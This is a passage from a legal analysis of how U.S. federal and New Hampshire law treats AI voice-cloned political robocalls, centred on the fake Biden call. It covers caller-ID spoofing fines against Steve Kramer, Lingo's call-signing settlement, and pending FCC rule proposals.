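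In *Newell v. JR Capital, LLC*, McHugh (2025), a federal judge in Pennsylvania, sorted the rules by asking which subsection could have authorized them. Jourey Newell had sued under a neighboring rule about caller ID after receiving five marketing texts that didn't name the company that sent them. Section 227(d) concerns faxes, autodialers and artificial or recorded voices, but the caller ID rule also covers sales calls that a person dials by hand, so the FCC would have exceeded its powers if it had relied on § 227(d). McHugh concluded that the rule came from § 227(c) and that Newell could sue, though several other district courts had decided the opposite.

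Under McHugh's method, the identification rule in § 64.1200(b) fits within § 227(d) because it applies only to artificial and recorded messages, so call recipients cannot sue under it. The identification rule in § 64.1200(d) also applies to live sales calls, so it fits better within § 227(c), and McHugh noted that courts had already allowed suits under it.

Section 227(c) doesn't help someone who receives an anonymous political recording. It covers "telephone solicitations", which Congress defined as calls that encourage people to buy, rent or invest in something, so the FCC probably could not have relied on it to regulate a message about a primary. A person who got only one call also couldn't sue under it, because it requires more than one call in 12 months.

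Such a person would do better to sue under § 227(b), relying on the landline exemption. As with the voters' complaint about the opt-out, the argument would be that a caller who doesn't meet the exemption's conditions needed consent. The argument is weaker when the message omits the caller's name, because the exemption mentions opt-out requests but not identification. A plaintiff could reply that people cannot effectively ask an unknown caller to stop.

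The plaintiff must also show that the missing information harmed him. In *Luckau v. Sunrun*, decided in California in September 2025, Luckau complained that recorded sales messages about solar energy did not identify the caller properly. By his own account, the messages gave a company name and a number that Sunrun used for opt-outs. The judge found that the identification rule was part of the procedure for keeping a do-not-call list, and that Luckau's injury did not come from any breach of the rule.

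TCPAWorld's *No DNC Request No Claim* (2025) concludes that only someone who has asked for the calls to stop can enforce the rule. The passage it quotes is narrower, because the judge also pointed out that any breach had not left Luckau "unable to determine how to make a stop request". The New Hampshire voters did allege that problem, saying they could not tell who was responsible for the call and had no workable way to opt out.

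Section 227(d) may have another weakness, because its general prohibition, in § 227(d)(1), mentions faxes and calls made with an autodialer but not calls that use a recorded voice. A company that dials from a list could cite *Duguid* and argue that it has no autodialer and so has not broken § 227(d). The FCC would answer that Congress expressly ordered it to set standards for voice systems, and that this order would be pointless if callers could ignore the standards. The FCC's reading seems better, but it relies on the agency's general power to enforce its own rules.

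If the person called cannot sue over a violation of the identification rule, only the FCC and the state attorneys general can enforce it. A person whose consent was required but not obtained can still sue over the lack of consent. Someone who gets a political recording on a landline often cannot, so identifying the caller matters most on the calls where private enforcement is least certain.

### A true sponsor and a cloned voice

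Section 64.1200(b) requires a recorded message to identify who is responsible for the call. The caller does not have to say whose voice people are hearing, whether that person agreed to its use, or whether a machine produced it. The same three requirements apply to a candidate's own recording, an actor's impression of the candidate, and a clone of the candidate's voice.

Suppose a committee called Granite Ahead opposes a ballot measure that a popular retired senator supports. It clones her voice and records a message against the measure. The recording opens with "This is a message from Granite Ahead", offers a working opt-out within two seconds, and ends with the committee's telephone number. The committee shows its own number on caller ID and calls each landline once. The committee has met the FCC's requirements, and it doesn't need consent because the message is noncommercial. Many listeners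 will still think the senator has changed her mind and lent the committee her voice.

Small changes in the script would matter. If the voice says that the senator is responsible for the call, the message misidentifies the responsible party and breaks the first requirement. If it says "I'm the senator, calling for Granite Ahead", the responsible party's name is correct and only the speaker's is false. Section 64.1200(d)(4) might then apply, because callers using the landline exemption must also give "the name of the individual caller", and the senator is not calling anyone. But a committee can avoid this argument by leaving out her name and letting people recognize the voice.

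The same provision is hard to apply to a conversational agent. No individual caller is on the line, so an agent that introduces itself as "Amber" gives a name that belongs to nobody. The FCC could treat the operator as the individual caller or accept the committee's name alone. The rule's wording fits a live telemarketer and doesn't make clear which approach is correct.

If the committee's name was audible and came first, a lawyer for the senator would have a weak argument that the message did not identify its sponsor "clearly" because the famous voice drew attention away from the name. The requirement concerns how clearly the caller states its identity, and a listener could understand that statement and still be mistaken about the senator's involvement.

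The requirement also applies whether or not the rest of the message is true. The robocall that Wohl and Burkman sent in 2020 named both men and then lied about voting by mail. People could find out whom to blame, which has some value, but the names did not correct the lie.

The FCC's August 2024 proposal would have filled part of this gap by defining an "AI-generated call" and requiring callers to disclose their use of AI. As of 20 July 2026, § 64.1200 contained neither change. Paragraph (b) still had only the three requirements, and the definitions in paragraph (f) did not mention AI.

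People who received Granite Ahead's message would learn from such a disclosure that the senator had not spoken the words, but not whether she had approved them. Politicians can license clones of their own voices, so a listener might reasonably take "this call uses an AI-generated voice" to mean that she had licensed hers. For listeners to know whether she had, the caller would also have to say whether the person imitated had agreed.

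The FCC could probably base a disclosure rule on its power over "technical and procedural standards". Congress listed what those standards must require but did not say the list was exhaustive. A company could argue that it is, but the court in *Burdge* thought that "technical and procedural" covered a caller's duty to identify itself, and a statement about the voice is not very different. If the rule were based on § 227(d), however, people who received an undisclosed AI call would probably have no right to sue over the missing disclosure.

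### New Hampshire's rules on political calls

New Hampshire has two laws of its own about who is behind a political call, and the League and the voters sued under both. The U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire quotes them in its ruling. The first, RSA 664:14-a, forbids anyone to "deliver or knowingly cause to be delivered" a prerecorded political message unless the recording, or a live operator, gives certain information within the first 30 seconds:

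- the name of the candidate, ballot measure or organization on whose behalf the person is calling
- the name of the person or organization paying for the delivery, and of its treasurer if it has one

This requirement goes further than the FCC's rule because the message must tell listeners who paid for it. It also avoids some of the argument over who initiated a call. "Deliver" is a reasonable description of what Voice Broadcasting did, and "knowingly" applies to those who cause a delivery, not to those who make it. On that reading, the company would be liable for a recording without the required names even if it had never listened to it. Kramer caused the delivery and paid for it, and his name was not in the message.

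RSA 664:14-a covers only a "prerecorded" message, whereas § 227(b) also covers an artificial voice. The state law may therefore not cover an AI agent that composes its replies during the call, even when the agent is campaigning for a candidate.

The second law, RSA 664:14-b, forbids anyone to "knowingly misrepresent the origin" of calls that expressly or implicitly support or oppose a party, measure or person at an election, or that contain any information about a candidate or party. A caller can break the law by showing a false caller ID number, unless the sponsor can directly receive return calls at that number. A caller can also break it by making a call while knowing that someone else has falsified its origin.

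The legislature wrote that misrepresentation "shall not be limited to" these examples, so one could argue that a cloned voice can misrepresent a call's origin. The New Hampshire message fits this argument well. The voice sounded like the president's and spoke of what "we" needed to do to elect Democrats, which suggested that the call came from him or his campaign. Under this argument, Kramer would have broken the law even if he had displayed his own number, as long as nobody could reach him on it. If people could reach him there, he might have tried to rely on the exception, though it seems intended for caller ID rather than a false voice.

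Granite Ahead would be in a stronger position than Kramer under both laws. It could satisfy the first by also naming its payer and treasurer at the start of the message. Under the second, it could argue that it had given the call's true origin and that the imitation concerned only who was speaking. The senator's supporters would have to persuade a court that a call has two origins, the organization that sends it and the person who seems to be talking.

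In 2003, one of the main sponsors of the bill that became RSA 664:14-a told a House committee that spoofed political robocalls kept voters from knowing who had called, who had paid and whether a candidate endorsed the message. The legislature responded by requiring the calls to give names. That was a sensible answer to false endorsements at the time, but it is a poor one when the endorsement is in a clone of the candidate's own voice.

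People who sue under either law must show that the violation injured them. In *O'Brien v. New Hampshire Democratic Party* (2014), a candidate sued over a misleading robocall about him that lacked the required names, though he had not received the call himself. The New Hampshire Supreme Court held that being the subject of an unlawful message was not an injury in itself, so he could not sue. A politician whose voice is cloned would face the same obstacle, but unlike O'Brien he might be able to show a specific harm, such as lost votes or donations.

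McAuliffe distinguished the three New Hampshire voters from O'Brien because they had received the call themselves. He was less sure that the League could sue, since it had not clearly explained how the missing names had hurt it. He didn't have to decide that question, because one plaintiff with a valid claim was enough.

### State rules and the federal standards

A state that wants to require callers to announce an AI voice has to consider § 227(f)(1). Under that provision, the TCPA does not override state laws that ban artificial or recorded voice messages or impose "more restrictive intrastate requirements" on them. The exception is "the standards prescribed under subsection (d)", which cover identification.

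A robocaller could use that exception to attack a state disclosure law, arguing that § 227(d) covers compulsory announcements in recorded messages and that Congress wanted one national standard. The state would reply that the FCC has set no standard on disclosing AI, so there is nothing for its law to contradict. It could add that Congress let states ban artificial voices altogether, so they should also be able to take the milder step of allowing them with a label. The state has the stronger argument as long as the FCC has no disclosure rule for AI. If the FCC adopted one under § 227(d), a state with a stricter rule would be in a weaker position, and some listeners could end up with less protection.

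The same argument could be made against RSA 664:14-a, which also prescribes what a recorded message must contain. In addition, Congress expressly protected only "intrastate" requirements, meaning state rules for calls within a state. Voice Broadcasting is a Texas company, and calls from Texas to New Hampshire would not qualify. That doesn't automatically make the state's law invalid for such calls, but the state can't rely on § 227(f)(1) to defend it. McAuliffe addressed neither point when he let the claims under New Hampshire law go forward, because Voice Broadcasting and Life had argued only that nobody was injured.

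States have a stronger legal position when they use laws that do not regulate the contents of robocalls. Under § 227(g)(6), the subsection on state enforcement does not stop state officials from going to their own courts over a violation of "any general civil or criminal statute". A law against voter suppression is a natural example, and New Hampshire charged Kramer under one.

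## False caller ID and the signing of calls by phone companies

New Hampshire prosecuted Kramer for voter suppression and the voters sued over the recorded voice, but the FCC fined him for falsifying the phone number on the caller ID. The Truth in Caller ID Act forbids displaying a false number only when the caller intends to cheat or harm someone, so a doctor can legally call a patient from her own cell phone and show the clinic's number.

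The FCC therefore had to find that Kramer caused the transmission, that he acted knowingly, that the number was misleading or inaccurate, and that he intended fraud or harm. He acknowledged the charges by email on the day the agency released them but never answered them, so they went uncontested.

### The evidence against Kramer

Voice Broadcasting, not Kramer, sent out the calls with Sullivan's number on them. But the FCC's rule covers a person who causes a false display "directly, or indirectly", and the FCC found that Kramer had done so by giving the company the date, time, call list, recording and number to display. The causation element avoids most of the argument over who "initiated" the calls, because a person can cause a false display without placing the call.

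Voice Broadcasting also caused the false caller ID to be displayed, in the ordinary sense of "caused." But the FCC ended its investigation with actions against only Kramer and Lingo, and gave no reason for leaving the company out. To act against Voice Broadcasting, the FCC would have had to show that the company meant to defraud or harm someone, and Kramer had said in a podcast interview that it "had no knowledge" of what he was doing.

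The statute puts the word "knowingly" next to "transmit", so on a literal reading the caller ID service has to know the information is false. The FCC's rule applies the word to the person behind the call, which makes better sense. On that reading, Kramer himself supplied the evidence of knowledge. He told investigators that giving out Sullivan's number was "a deliberate move by me" and that "I don't do anything by accident." He couldn't remember her name when they asked, but he had wanted to use the number of the write-in campaign's treasurer, whoever that was.

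The FCC found the number inaccurate because it belonged to someone with no part in the calls. It also found the number misleading because the New Hampshire area code suggested a local caller and because the number led to Sullivan, a prominent Democrat, which the FCC thought added "significant legitimacy" to the message. The evidence for that last point is thin. Sullivan's spouse held the account, and a woman who had received the call told Sullivan that her screen showed the spouse's name, which few voters would have connected with the party. The FCC's finding didn't depend on this point, since the number was false whoever owned it, and Kramer admitted that he chose the area code to get more people to pick up.

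To decide whether he intended fraud, the FCC borrowed the traditional elements of the civil wrong: a false statement, about something that matters, made by a person who knows it is false and means to deceive. The usual fifth element is that the victim relied on the statement. The FCC does not require it under this act, so it did not have to find a single voter who stayed at home. It identified three false statements:

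- President Biden had recorded the message.
- Voting in the primary would cost people their vote in November.
- Calling Sullivan's number would take them off the list.

Kramer knew that all three were false, because he had ordered the voice, had spent decades in elections and knew that Sullivan had no list. The FCC cited the imitation itself, the word "malarkey" and the choice of number as evidence that he wanted people to believe them. It also treated his remark to a television station about people "who thought they were duped" as an admission, but that is weaker evidence because it describes how people felt afterwards.

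The FCC found that Kramer intended to harm both the voters he tried to talk out of voting and Sullivan, whose phone rang all evening. The agency had treated unwanted return calls as harm in an earlier case against the telemarketer Adrian Abramovich. Kramer told investigators that automated calls always bring complaints, and that when he displays a campaign's number he asks for a line "that isn't going to get tied up". He knew that the number he displayed would draw complaint calls, but this time he used Sullivan's private cell phone number.

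The finding about Sullivan is the hardest to dispute because it doesn't depend on how anyone understood the message or whether Kramer was trying to teach the country about AI. That explanation doesn't help him much on fraud either. In the podcast he compared himself to someone who gets through airport security to expose its flaws, but such a tester has to fool the guards. He told investigators that people offended by the call "probably have more motivation to vote". If he believed that beforehand, it is some evidence that he didn't expect to keep them at home, but the script told them in three different ways not to vote on Tuesday.

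### What the cloned voice added to the case

The FCC wrote that a spoofing violation "is not dependent on the content of the call", but that a cloned voice combined with false caller ID "may further demonstrate" bad intent. The voice therefore helped establish that Kramer meant to deceive, and the agency considered it again when setting the size of the fine.

The FCC could have made its caller ID case against Kramer without the cloned voice. If an actor had read the same script in his own voice, Kramer would still have displayed a false number, misled people about voting in November and brought Sullivan a stream of complaints. The clone made his intent easier to prove, because ordering an imitation of the president is a deliberate act.

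If Kramer had used the cloned voice but displayed his own number and given it at the end of the message, the caller ID would have been accurate and the Truth in Caller ID Act would not have applied, even though the voice and the message were false. The FCC wrote that Kramer "likely realized" that a fake president calling from Kramer's own number would not disrupt the election as he intended.

That is plausible, though the FCC may have overstated the difference. Most people wouldn't have recognized a consultant's number. Some would have ignored a call from out of state, but those who answered would have heard the same voice. Kramer would have been affected more, because people who called back on Sunday evening would have reached him, and reporters could have called him on Monday. Instead, he stayed out of the news for a month. The FCC could still have pursued charges over the missing name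 and the calls to cell phones without consent.

A more careful impersonator could lease a New Hampshire number that rang at his own office. The number would be accurate, but the FCC might still call it misleading, as it did Sullivan's area code, and the statute covers caller ID that is either misleading or inaccurate. But businesses often display local numbers in places where they have no office, and the number in Kramer's case was also false. A court might well decide that a number that reaches the caller is not misleading, and then look to other laws to address the deceptive voice.

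### Why the FCC did not charge him over the recorded voice

In its order fining Kramer, the FCC found violations only of § 227(e) and the matching rule, although it described the New Hampshire calls as "illegal prerecorded voice robocalls", summarized its February ruling on AI voices and cited the rule that a recorded message must name the caller. In its press release announcing the proposed fine, the FCC (2024) likewise accused Kramer of "apparent spoofing violations" and mentioned that AI voices are "artificial" under the TCPA only in a passage on its wider work.

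None of these documents explains the choice, so any fuller explanation is inference. Starks (2024) came closest among the commissioners. A footnote in *Statement of Commissioner Geoffrey Starks* recalls the TCPA fine on Wohl and Burkman as an earlier case of voter suppression by robocall, but it does not explain why the agency used a different provision this time.

The FCC most likely charged spoofing because it was easier to prove. Staff only had to confirm that each of the 3,000 calls they checked had displayed Sullivan's number. A charge under § 227(b) would have raised the disputes over landlines, consent and who initiated the calls.

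The timing of the February ruling is a less convincing explanation for the FCC's use of the spoofing law. Kramer could have objected that the agency declared AI voices artificial only after he had used one, but the FCC could have avoided that objection by calling the message prerecorded, which it plainly was. Under the spoofing law, the FCC also does not have to prove that a violation was willful or repeated, but this was a small advantage because the agency thought Kramer's conduct would "easily meet that standard".

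The consent rule was the simpler charge against Wohl and Burkman, who had not spoofed their number. In both cases the FCC seems to have chosen the violation it could prove from call records, without arguing over what the message meant.

### How phone companies sign calls

Spoofing is possible because phone companies have often let customers choose the number that recipients see. There are good reasons for this, as the doctor's case shows, but the company carrying a call may not know whether the number is the caller's. In the TRACED Act of 2019 (the Pallone-Thune Telephone Robocall Abuse Criminal Enforcement and Deterrence Act), Congress told the FCC to make phone companies adopt STIR/SHAKEN, a system for signing calls digitally. The requirement covers the parts of their networks that use internet technology, and the deadline for most companies was 30 June 2021.

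The FCC explained the process in the notice that proposed a fine against Lingo:

1. The originating provider decides how far it can vouch for the number and chooses a level of attestation: A, B or C.
2. It adds a signed record of the number and the level to the data that sets up the call. A digital certificate shows that the signature really comes from that company.
3. The record travels with the call through any companies in between.
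4. The recipient's phone company checks the signature and uses the level, along with other information, to decide how to treat the call. It may block the call or flag it as suspicious.

An industry body, the Secure Telephone Identity Governance Authority, decides how companies obtain certificates and keep them. The three levels come from a technical standard:

| Level | Signer put the call on the network | Signer knows its customer | Signer has verified the customer's link to the number |
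|---|---|---|---|
| A (full) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B (partial) | Yes | Yes | No |
| C (gateway) | No | No | No |

A typical C-level call comes from abroad, and the American company that signs it knows only that it received the call at its gateway.

Every column in the table covers what a company knows about its customer and a number. The signer chooses the level before anyone has spoken, so it has no information about the voice. A candidate's own recording and a clone of the candidate's voice should get the same signature if they come from the same customer and number. The signature doesn't show the recipient's phone company whether the message is true or whether the recipient agreed to get it. If Kramer had displayed his own number and Lingo had properly verified it, his calls could correctly have been signed at level A.

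The "customer" in an attestation may also not be the person behind the call. Lingo's customer was Life, which was carrying calls for Voice Broadcasting, whose client was Kramer. Even a correct A-level attestation from Lingo would have identified Life, not Kramer, who wrote the script.

### Lingo's signatures

On 30 June 2021, the deadline, Lingo certified to the FCC that it had put STIR/SHAKEN in place throughout its network. Two days later Life completed a one-page form that Lingo had drafted. The form stated that Life would identify its customers and had "a verified association with the telephone number used for the call".

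Lingo's policy was to sign a call at level A if Lingo had assigned the number to the customer. Life had also bought a connection called a SIP trunk, which let it display numbers from other carriers. Lingo signed calls showing those numbers at level A if the customer had made the promise on the form. Sullivan's cell phone service was from US Cellular, so nothing in Lingo's records could have connected her number with Life, but Lingo still signed the New Hampshire calls at level A.

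The FCC began on 6 February 2024 with a letter demanding that Lingo stop carrying illegal calls. The same day, it told all phone companies in the country that they could lawfully refuse all of Lingo's traffic if Lingo did not deal with the problem within 48 hours. This was probably a greater threat to Lingo than a fine, because a phone company cannot stay in business if no other company accepts its calls. Lingo replied the next day.

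Lingo's explanation then changed. On 20 February it told the FCC that a switch had "inadvertently" signed Life's calls at level A. Five weeks later, in answer to a subpoena, it said that it had verified the number "through a contractual relationship with Life", meaning the form. The FCC said it still didn't know which account was right. The first account blames a faulty switch and the second describes a deliberate policy, so they conflict unless Lingo meant that its switch had applied a policy it now regretted.

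In May 2024 the FCC proposed a $2 million penalty against Lingo, $1,000 for each of the 2,000 calls it had checked. It had never set a penalty for wrong signatures, so it used the figure from its spoofing cases. The FCC charged Lingo, over a single evening's traffic, with not "fully" implementing the signing system, because Lingo gave the calls an A without verifying anything. It did not accuse Lingo of spoofing or of knowing that the calls were fraudulent, which makes a signing case much easier to bring than a TCPA claim against a phone company. Florida's suit against Smartbiz, for example, relied on some 250 earlier notices of fraudulent calls.

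Lingo had a reasonable defense. The technical standard allows a company to give an A to another carrier's number if it has found that the customer may use it, and lists a "business agreement" as one way to find out. Commissioner Nathan Simington thought Lingo "probably complied with industry standards", lax as they were (*Statement of Commissioner Nathan Simington*, 2024). He objected that the FCC had never defined "reasonable" checks on customers and was now making a rule by punishing someone for breaking it. Commissioner Brendan Carr raised a similar worry about "rulemaking through enforcement". Both men voted with the majority but said they agreed only with the result.

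The FCC had already answered the argument about agreements, writing that a "generic, blanket, check-the-box" form shifts the whole duty onto the customer. The FCC has the better case on the wording of the standard, since level A requires that the signing company "has established a verified association" with the number, and a customer's promise about every number it will ever use does not verify any of them. But the mention of business agreements gave Lingo some ground for its reading, and Simington was right that no FCC rule specified how much checking was enough.

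It is uncertain how much difference an accurate signature would have made. The FCC wrote at one point that proper checks "could have potentially limited" the damage, and at another that they would "likely" have exposed the hoax and prevented it. A check would have shown that the number wasn't Life's, and Lingo could then have refused the calls or signed them B, which would have made them more likely to be flagged. The FCC's more cautious statement is safer, though, because Lingo carried only some of the calls and the agency didn't estimate how many a B signature would have stopped.

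### The consent decree of August 2024

Lingo and the FCC settled on 21 August 2024, before the agency had ruled on the fine. Lingo agreed to pay $1 million, half the proposed amount, with $100,000 due within 30 days and then three payments of $300,000 over the next year. The FCC called the settlement's compliance plan the first of its kind in an announcement reproduced in Telecompetitor's *FCC Settles Robocall Case for $1M* (2024). Lingo had earlier called the case an attempt to impose new rules retroactively, according to WBUR's *Company that sent AI calls mimicking Biden's voice to N.H. voters* (2024).

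Lingo admitted only some facts, and only for the FCC's purposes. These facts are slightly more favorable to Lingo than the earlier notice, in which the FCC wrote that Lingo had relied "solely" on the form. In the agreed version, Lingo also relied on its past research into Life and on Life's traffic over 16 years as a customer. Lingo admitted that it did nothing more to find out whether Life's customers could use Sullivan's number.

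Six days later Lingo filed a copy of the decree with the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire, where the voters' suit was pending. Its main terms run for three years, and the FCC may add a year for each breach:

- Signatures: Lingo may give an A only to a number that it has itself provided to the caller.
- Business customers: before selling a SIP trunk, Lingo must obtain records of the customer's legal name, address and place of formation, recent proof of good standing, and a description of what it does, for which "political consulting" is one of the examples. It must also confirm that no court or agency has found that the customer broke the robocall laws.
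- Other phone companies: Lingo must check that a company sending it calls has answered traceback requests on time for the past year and forbids unlawful traffic in its contracts.
- Payment: Lingo may not accept cryptocurrency, gift cards or cash for carrying calls.

These "know your customer" terms resemble the checks a bank makes before it opens an account. Most of them would not have stopped the New Hampshire calls, because Life was a real company with a long history and could probably have produced every document on the list. The decree does not require Lingo to identify a customer's customers, so Kramer's name need not have come up. The limit on A-level signatures is the term that would have mattered, because it is simple to apply and would have ruled out an A for Sullivan's number. It is also stricter than the industry standard, which lets a company vouch for another carrier's number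 with good evidence.

The voters and the League were not satisfied. The League of Women Voters' *Plaintiffs' Response to Notice of Settlement* (2024) notes that Lingo had 90 days to adopt the new operating procedures, so the deadline was 19 November, two weeks after the presidential election. North Carolina was due to start mailing absentee ballots within a week, and Minnesota would open early voting in three weeks. Lingo also had 15 days to report any breach, long enough for thousands of unlawful calls to go out before an election. The plaintiffs asked the court to order Lingo to change its practices immediately.

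The criticism of the timetable was sound, since the limit on A-level signatures was one of the procedures Lingo could delay until November. The lawyers went too far when they called Lingo's compliance program "non-existent". They inferred this from its promise to write a manual and train its staff, but according to the decree, the new procedures add to measures Lingo already had. They had a stronger reply to Lingo's argument that the decree weakened the voters' claims because the FCC had not accused it of breaking the TCPA, the Voting Rights Act or state election law. They answered that Lingo had cited nothing to show that the FCC could enforce the Voting Rights Act or state election law, and that an agency's choice of one charge does not clear a company of others. The court had not ruled on the request when the claim against Lingo ended.

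### What the FCC proposed in 2026

Simington had urged the FCC to write clear standards "immediately". Nearly two years later, with Carr as chairman, the FCC acknowledged a gap between its general rule and the rigorous checks it wanted in its *Further Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), adopted on 30 April. The rule, 47 CFR § 64.1200(n)(4), requires an originating provider to take "affirmative, effective measures" against illegal calls, including knowing its customers, but doesn't specify what those measures are. In an earlier order, the FCC had told companies that they could comply "in a number of ways".

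The agency drew on the Lingo decree and the rules against money laundering. It asked for comment on requiring originating providers to obtain every new or renewing customer's name, physical address, government-issued identification number and a second telephone number. High-volume callers would also have to state why they wanted the service and give the IP address they would call from. Providers would check these details against records and keep them for four years after the customer left, which matches the time the FCC has to act against spoofing. The notice lists warning signs such as a virtual office, a new website or payment in cryptocurrency.

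The FCC also proposed a starting penalty of $2,500 for each illegal call when a company breaks the rule. At that rate, the 2,000 calls in Lingo's case would have come to $5 million. Because a company that handled one bad customer carelessly could owe so much, the FCC asked whether it should protect companies that meet set standards from enforcement. It also asked about the cost to small providers and about privacy, since phone companies would have to store identity documents for many people who never make a robocall.

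The Cloud Communications Alliance, an industry group, wanted companies to be able to rely on checks that others had done. The FCC declined to propose this because it could create a loophole. Lingo had done much the same thing when it let Life vouch for the numbers.

Comments on the plan were due by 25 June and replies by 27 July, according to Mondaq's *FCC Sets Comment Deadlines in the Expanded Know Your Customer Rulemaking Proceeding* (2026). If the FCC adopts the plan, investigators should find it easier to identify callers after the calls are made. Like the decree, it would have a limited effect on a scheme such as Kramer's, because he was never Lingo's customer.

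The proposals of 20 May 2026 come closer to addressing the weakness he used. They cover "know your upstream provider" duties, the checks a phone company makes on the companies that send it calls. The FCC's *Improving the Effectiveness of the Robocall Mitigation Database* (2026) lists five: collecting detailed information about the other company, looking into its compliance with FCC rules, verifying the information it provides, monitoring it, and cutting it off if it is a likely source of illegal calls. The FCC would also write the A, B and C levels into its own rules, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). Mondaq's *FCC Targets Robocall Bad Actor Providers* describes a draft under which a company giving an A would need support for both its customer's identity and the customer's right to the number. That would answer part of Simington's complaint, though companies could still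 disagree about what counts as support.

Another change is perhaps the most important, according to *FCC Know-Your-Upstream-Provider and SHAKEN rules adopted* by TransNexus, a company that sells call-signing software. The provider that deals directly with the caller would set the call's attestation level, even if it only resells another company's service. TransNexus calls these measures rules, but in July the FCC still described them as proposals.

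Under that change, Life or Voice Broadcasting, rather than Lingo, might have had to choose the attestation level for Sullivan's number, depending on which of them the FCC counted as a provider. Voice Broadcasting knew Kramer and had his instructions about the number, so it could have asked him whose it was. It could also have signed the calls at level A without asking, much as Life had ticked the box in 2021, but the false signature would then have been its own.

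A company that signs calls falsely could be fined and could also lose its entry in the FCC's Robocall Mitigation Database, which holds more than 11,000 filings. Phone companies may take calls directly from another provider only if it has a valid entry there. On 22 July 2026 the FCC proposed new ways to remove bad providers from the database and keep them from returning.

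## How federal fines are set, challenged and collected

The FCC can allow phone companies to refuse a bad provider's calls, but it can't force anyone to pay a fine. If a fine goes unpaid, only the Justice Department can sue to collect it, and it may decide not to. The department doesn't seem to have sued to collect Kramer's $6 million forfeiture.

### From notice to order

The TCPA is part of the Communications Act of 1934, and section 503(b) of that act gives the FCC two ways to fine someone. One is a formal hearing, which the agency doesn't use in practice, according to the Supreme Court's *FCC v. AT&T, Inc* (2026), a ruling on fines against two cell phone carriers. The other takes place in writing. In Kramer's case it went like this:

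1. Notice: the FCC sends a notice of apparent liability, which sets out the suspected violations, the facts and a proposed amount. The commissioners adopted Kramer's on 23 May 2024.
2. Reply: the person can pay, or explain in writing why the FCC should reduce or cancel the fine. Kramer did neither.
3. Order: the commissioners decide whether the person is liable and for how much. They voted on Kramer's order on 26 September and released it on the 30th.
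4. Payment: Kramer had 30 days from the release, until 30 October 2024, and could ask to pay in installments.
5. Collection: if the fine is unpaid, the FCC may refer it to the Justice Department, which has five years from the order to sue.

For some violations, the FCC must send a warning, called a citation, before it can fine someone who holds no FCC license. The Truth in Caller ID Act removes that step for spoofing, so the agency could fine Kramer for a first offense.

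Answering a notice can lower the penalty. Verizon's reply to a notice about its customers' location data led the FCC to reduce its penalty, and Lingo settled for half of what the agency had proposed. Because Kramer did not reply, the commissioners saw no reason to change the amount.

### How the FCC reached $6 million

*In the Matter of Steve Kramer* (2024), the FCC order that imposed the fine, shows how it was calculated. The law allowed up to $14,067 for each spoofed call. The FCC usually adjusts its maximums for inflation every year, but they stayed at their 2025 levels in 2026 because a government shutdown made the price data unavailable, according to *White House Freezes FCC Penalties at 2025 Levels* (Coats, 2026).

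The commissioners started from $1,000 a call, the figure they had used in earlier cases of mass spoofing. They doubled it because Kramer had acted deliberately, his conduct was egregious, and he had caused substantial harm to voters and to Sullivan. They added that using AI to clone the president's voice called for a larger penalty "as a matter of justice", but did not set a separate amount for the cloning. They then multiplied $2,000 by the 3,000 calls that staff had checked.

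| Basis | Calls | Rate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checked calls, before doubling | 3,000 | $1,000 | $3,000,000 |
| The fine imposed | 3,000 | $2,000 | $6,000,000 |
| Every call at the same rate | 9,581 | $2,000 | $19,162,000 |
| Checked calls at the legal maximum | 3,000 | $14,067 | $42,201,000 |
| Every call at the legal maximum | 9,581 | $14,067 | $134,775,927 |

The fine comes to about $626 for each of the 9,581 calls. The FCC said it used a sample because checking every call can take a long time, and a fine based on some of them can be large enough to punish the caller and deter others. But it did not explain why staff checked 3,000 calls rather than 1,000 or 9,000, and that choice affected the total more than the doubling did. The fine reflects the amount the agency thought suitable more than the number of violations.

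A month before the vote, Carr had criticized the FCC for "stacked penalties, creative math" and other habits in a case about children's television. He complained that the agency avoided the legal limits on fines by treating one incident as many violations. That objection to Kramer's fine is weak because each robocall was a separate call, and the FCC based the fine on fewer than a third of them.

Congress also told the FCC to consider a person's ability to pay. The commissioners quoted that requirement but did not discuss what Kramer could afford, and he had given them no information about it.

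### Whether Kramer has paid

There seems to be no public report that Kramer has paid any of the fine or that the Justice Department has sued him for it. His spokesperson declined to comment when the commissioners voted, according to NHPR's *Alleged coordinator of faked Biden robocall slapped with $6M fine*. He could have paid privately, but a lawsuit would be harder to miss because it would appear in public court records and the calls had drawn national news coverage.

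CyberScoop's *FCC hits operative behind New Hampshire robocall with $6 million fine* reported that the Justice Department would be enlisted if Kramer missed the deadline, but the order says only that the FCC "may" refer the case. It is not publicly known whether the agency did so. The government has until late September 2029 to sue, and the debt earns no interest in the meantime.

### Simington's dissent and the right to a jury

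Commissioner Simington dissented from the order against Kramer, according to its heading. Rosenworcel and Gomez published statements with the order, but Simington did not, so any explanation of his dissent has to rely on what he wrote elsewhere.

Three weeks earlier, the FCC had released an order fining Sinclair and other television companies for showing commercials for a Hot Wheels toy during a Hot Wheels program, which breaks the rules for children's television. Simington did not dispute the violations, but he wrote that he was "obligated to dissent from any decision purporting to impose a monetary forfeiture" until the agency worked out the limits of its powers, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Supreme Court's Jarkesy Ruling Popping up in FCC Enforcement Actions* (2024). When he later dissented without explanation from fines on radio operators, an FCC spokesperson referred reporters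 to the same statement, according to Radio World's *Simington Dissents Are Due to Concern Over FCC's Forfeitures*. The same objection almost certainly explains his vote on Kramer too.

In April 2024, Commissioner Nathan Simington objected mainly to how the FCC calculated its fines on the big cell phone carriers (Simington, 2024, *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Nathan Simington*). By September, he objected on constitutional grounds, based on a Supreme Court decision from June.

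In that decision, *SEC v. Jarkesy*, the Court held that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices the financial markets, could not impose penalties for securities fraud in its own proceedings. The Seventh Amendment preserves the right to a jury in "suits at common law" over more than $20. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026), the Court reasoned that a penalty meant to punish is a kind of remedy that courts with juries traditionally gave, and that securities fraud closely resembles the old civil wrong of fraud. The Court also declined to apply the "public rights" exception, which lets agencies decide matters such as immigration and public benefits without a jury.

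Kramer's case looks more like *Jarkesy* than the Hot Wheels fines do, because the FCC used the traditional elements of fraud to find that he intended to defraud voters. The Hot Wheels fines, which were over toy commercials, have no obvious counterpart in common law.

The FCC answered the constitutional argument in a footnote to the Hot Wheels order. It argued that anyone who refuses to pay can have a jury trial if the Justice Department sues, and that FCC cases concern public rights anyway. Lawyers predicted that courts would reject the jury-trial argument because the department doesn't pursue most forfeitures, according to Communications Daily's *Simington Vows Dissent From All Cash Forfeitures Post-Jarkesy in Kidvid Fine Opposition* (2024).

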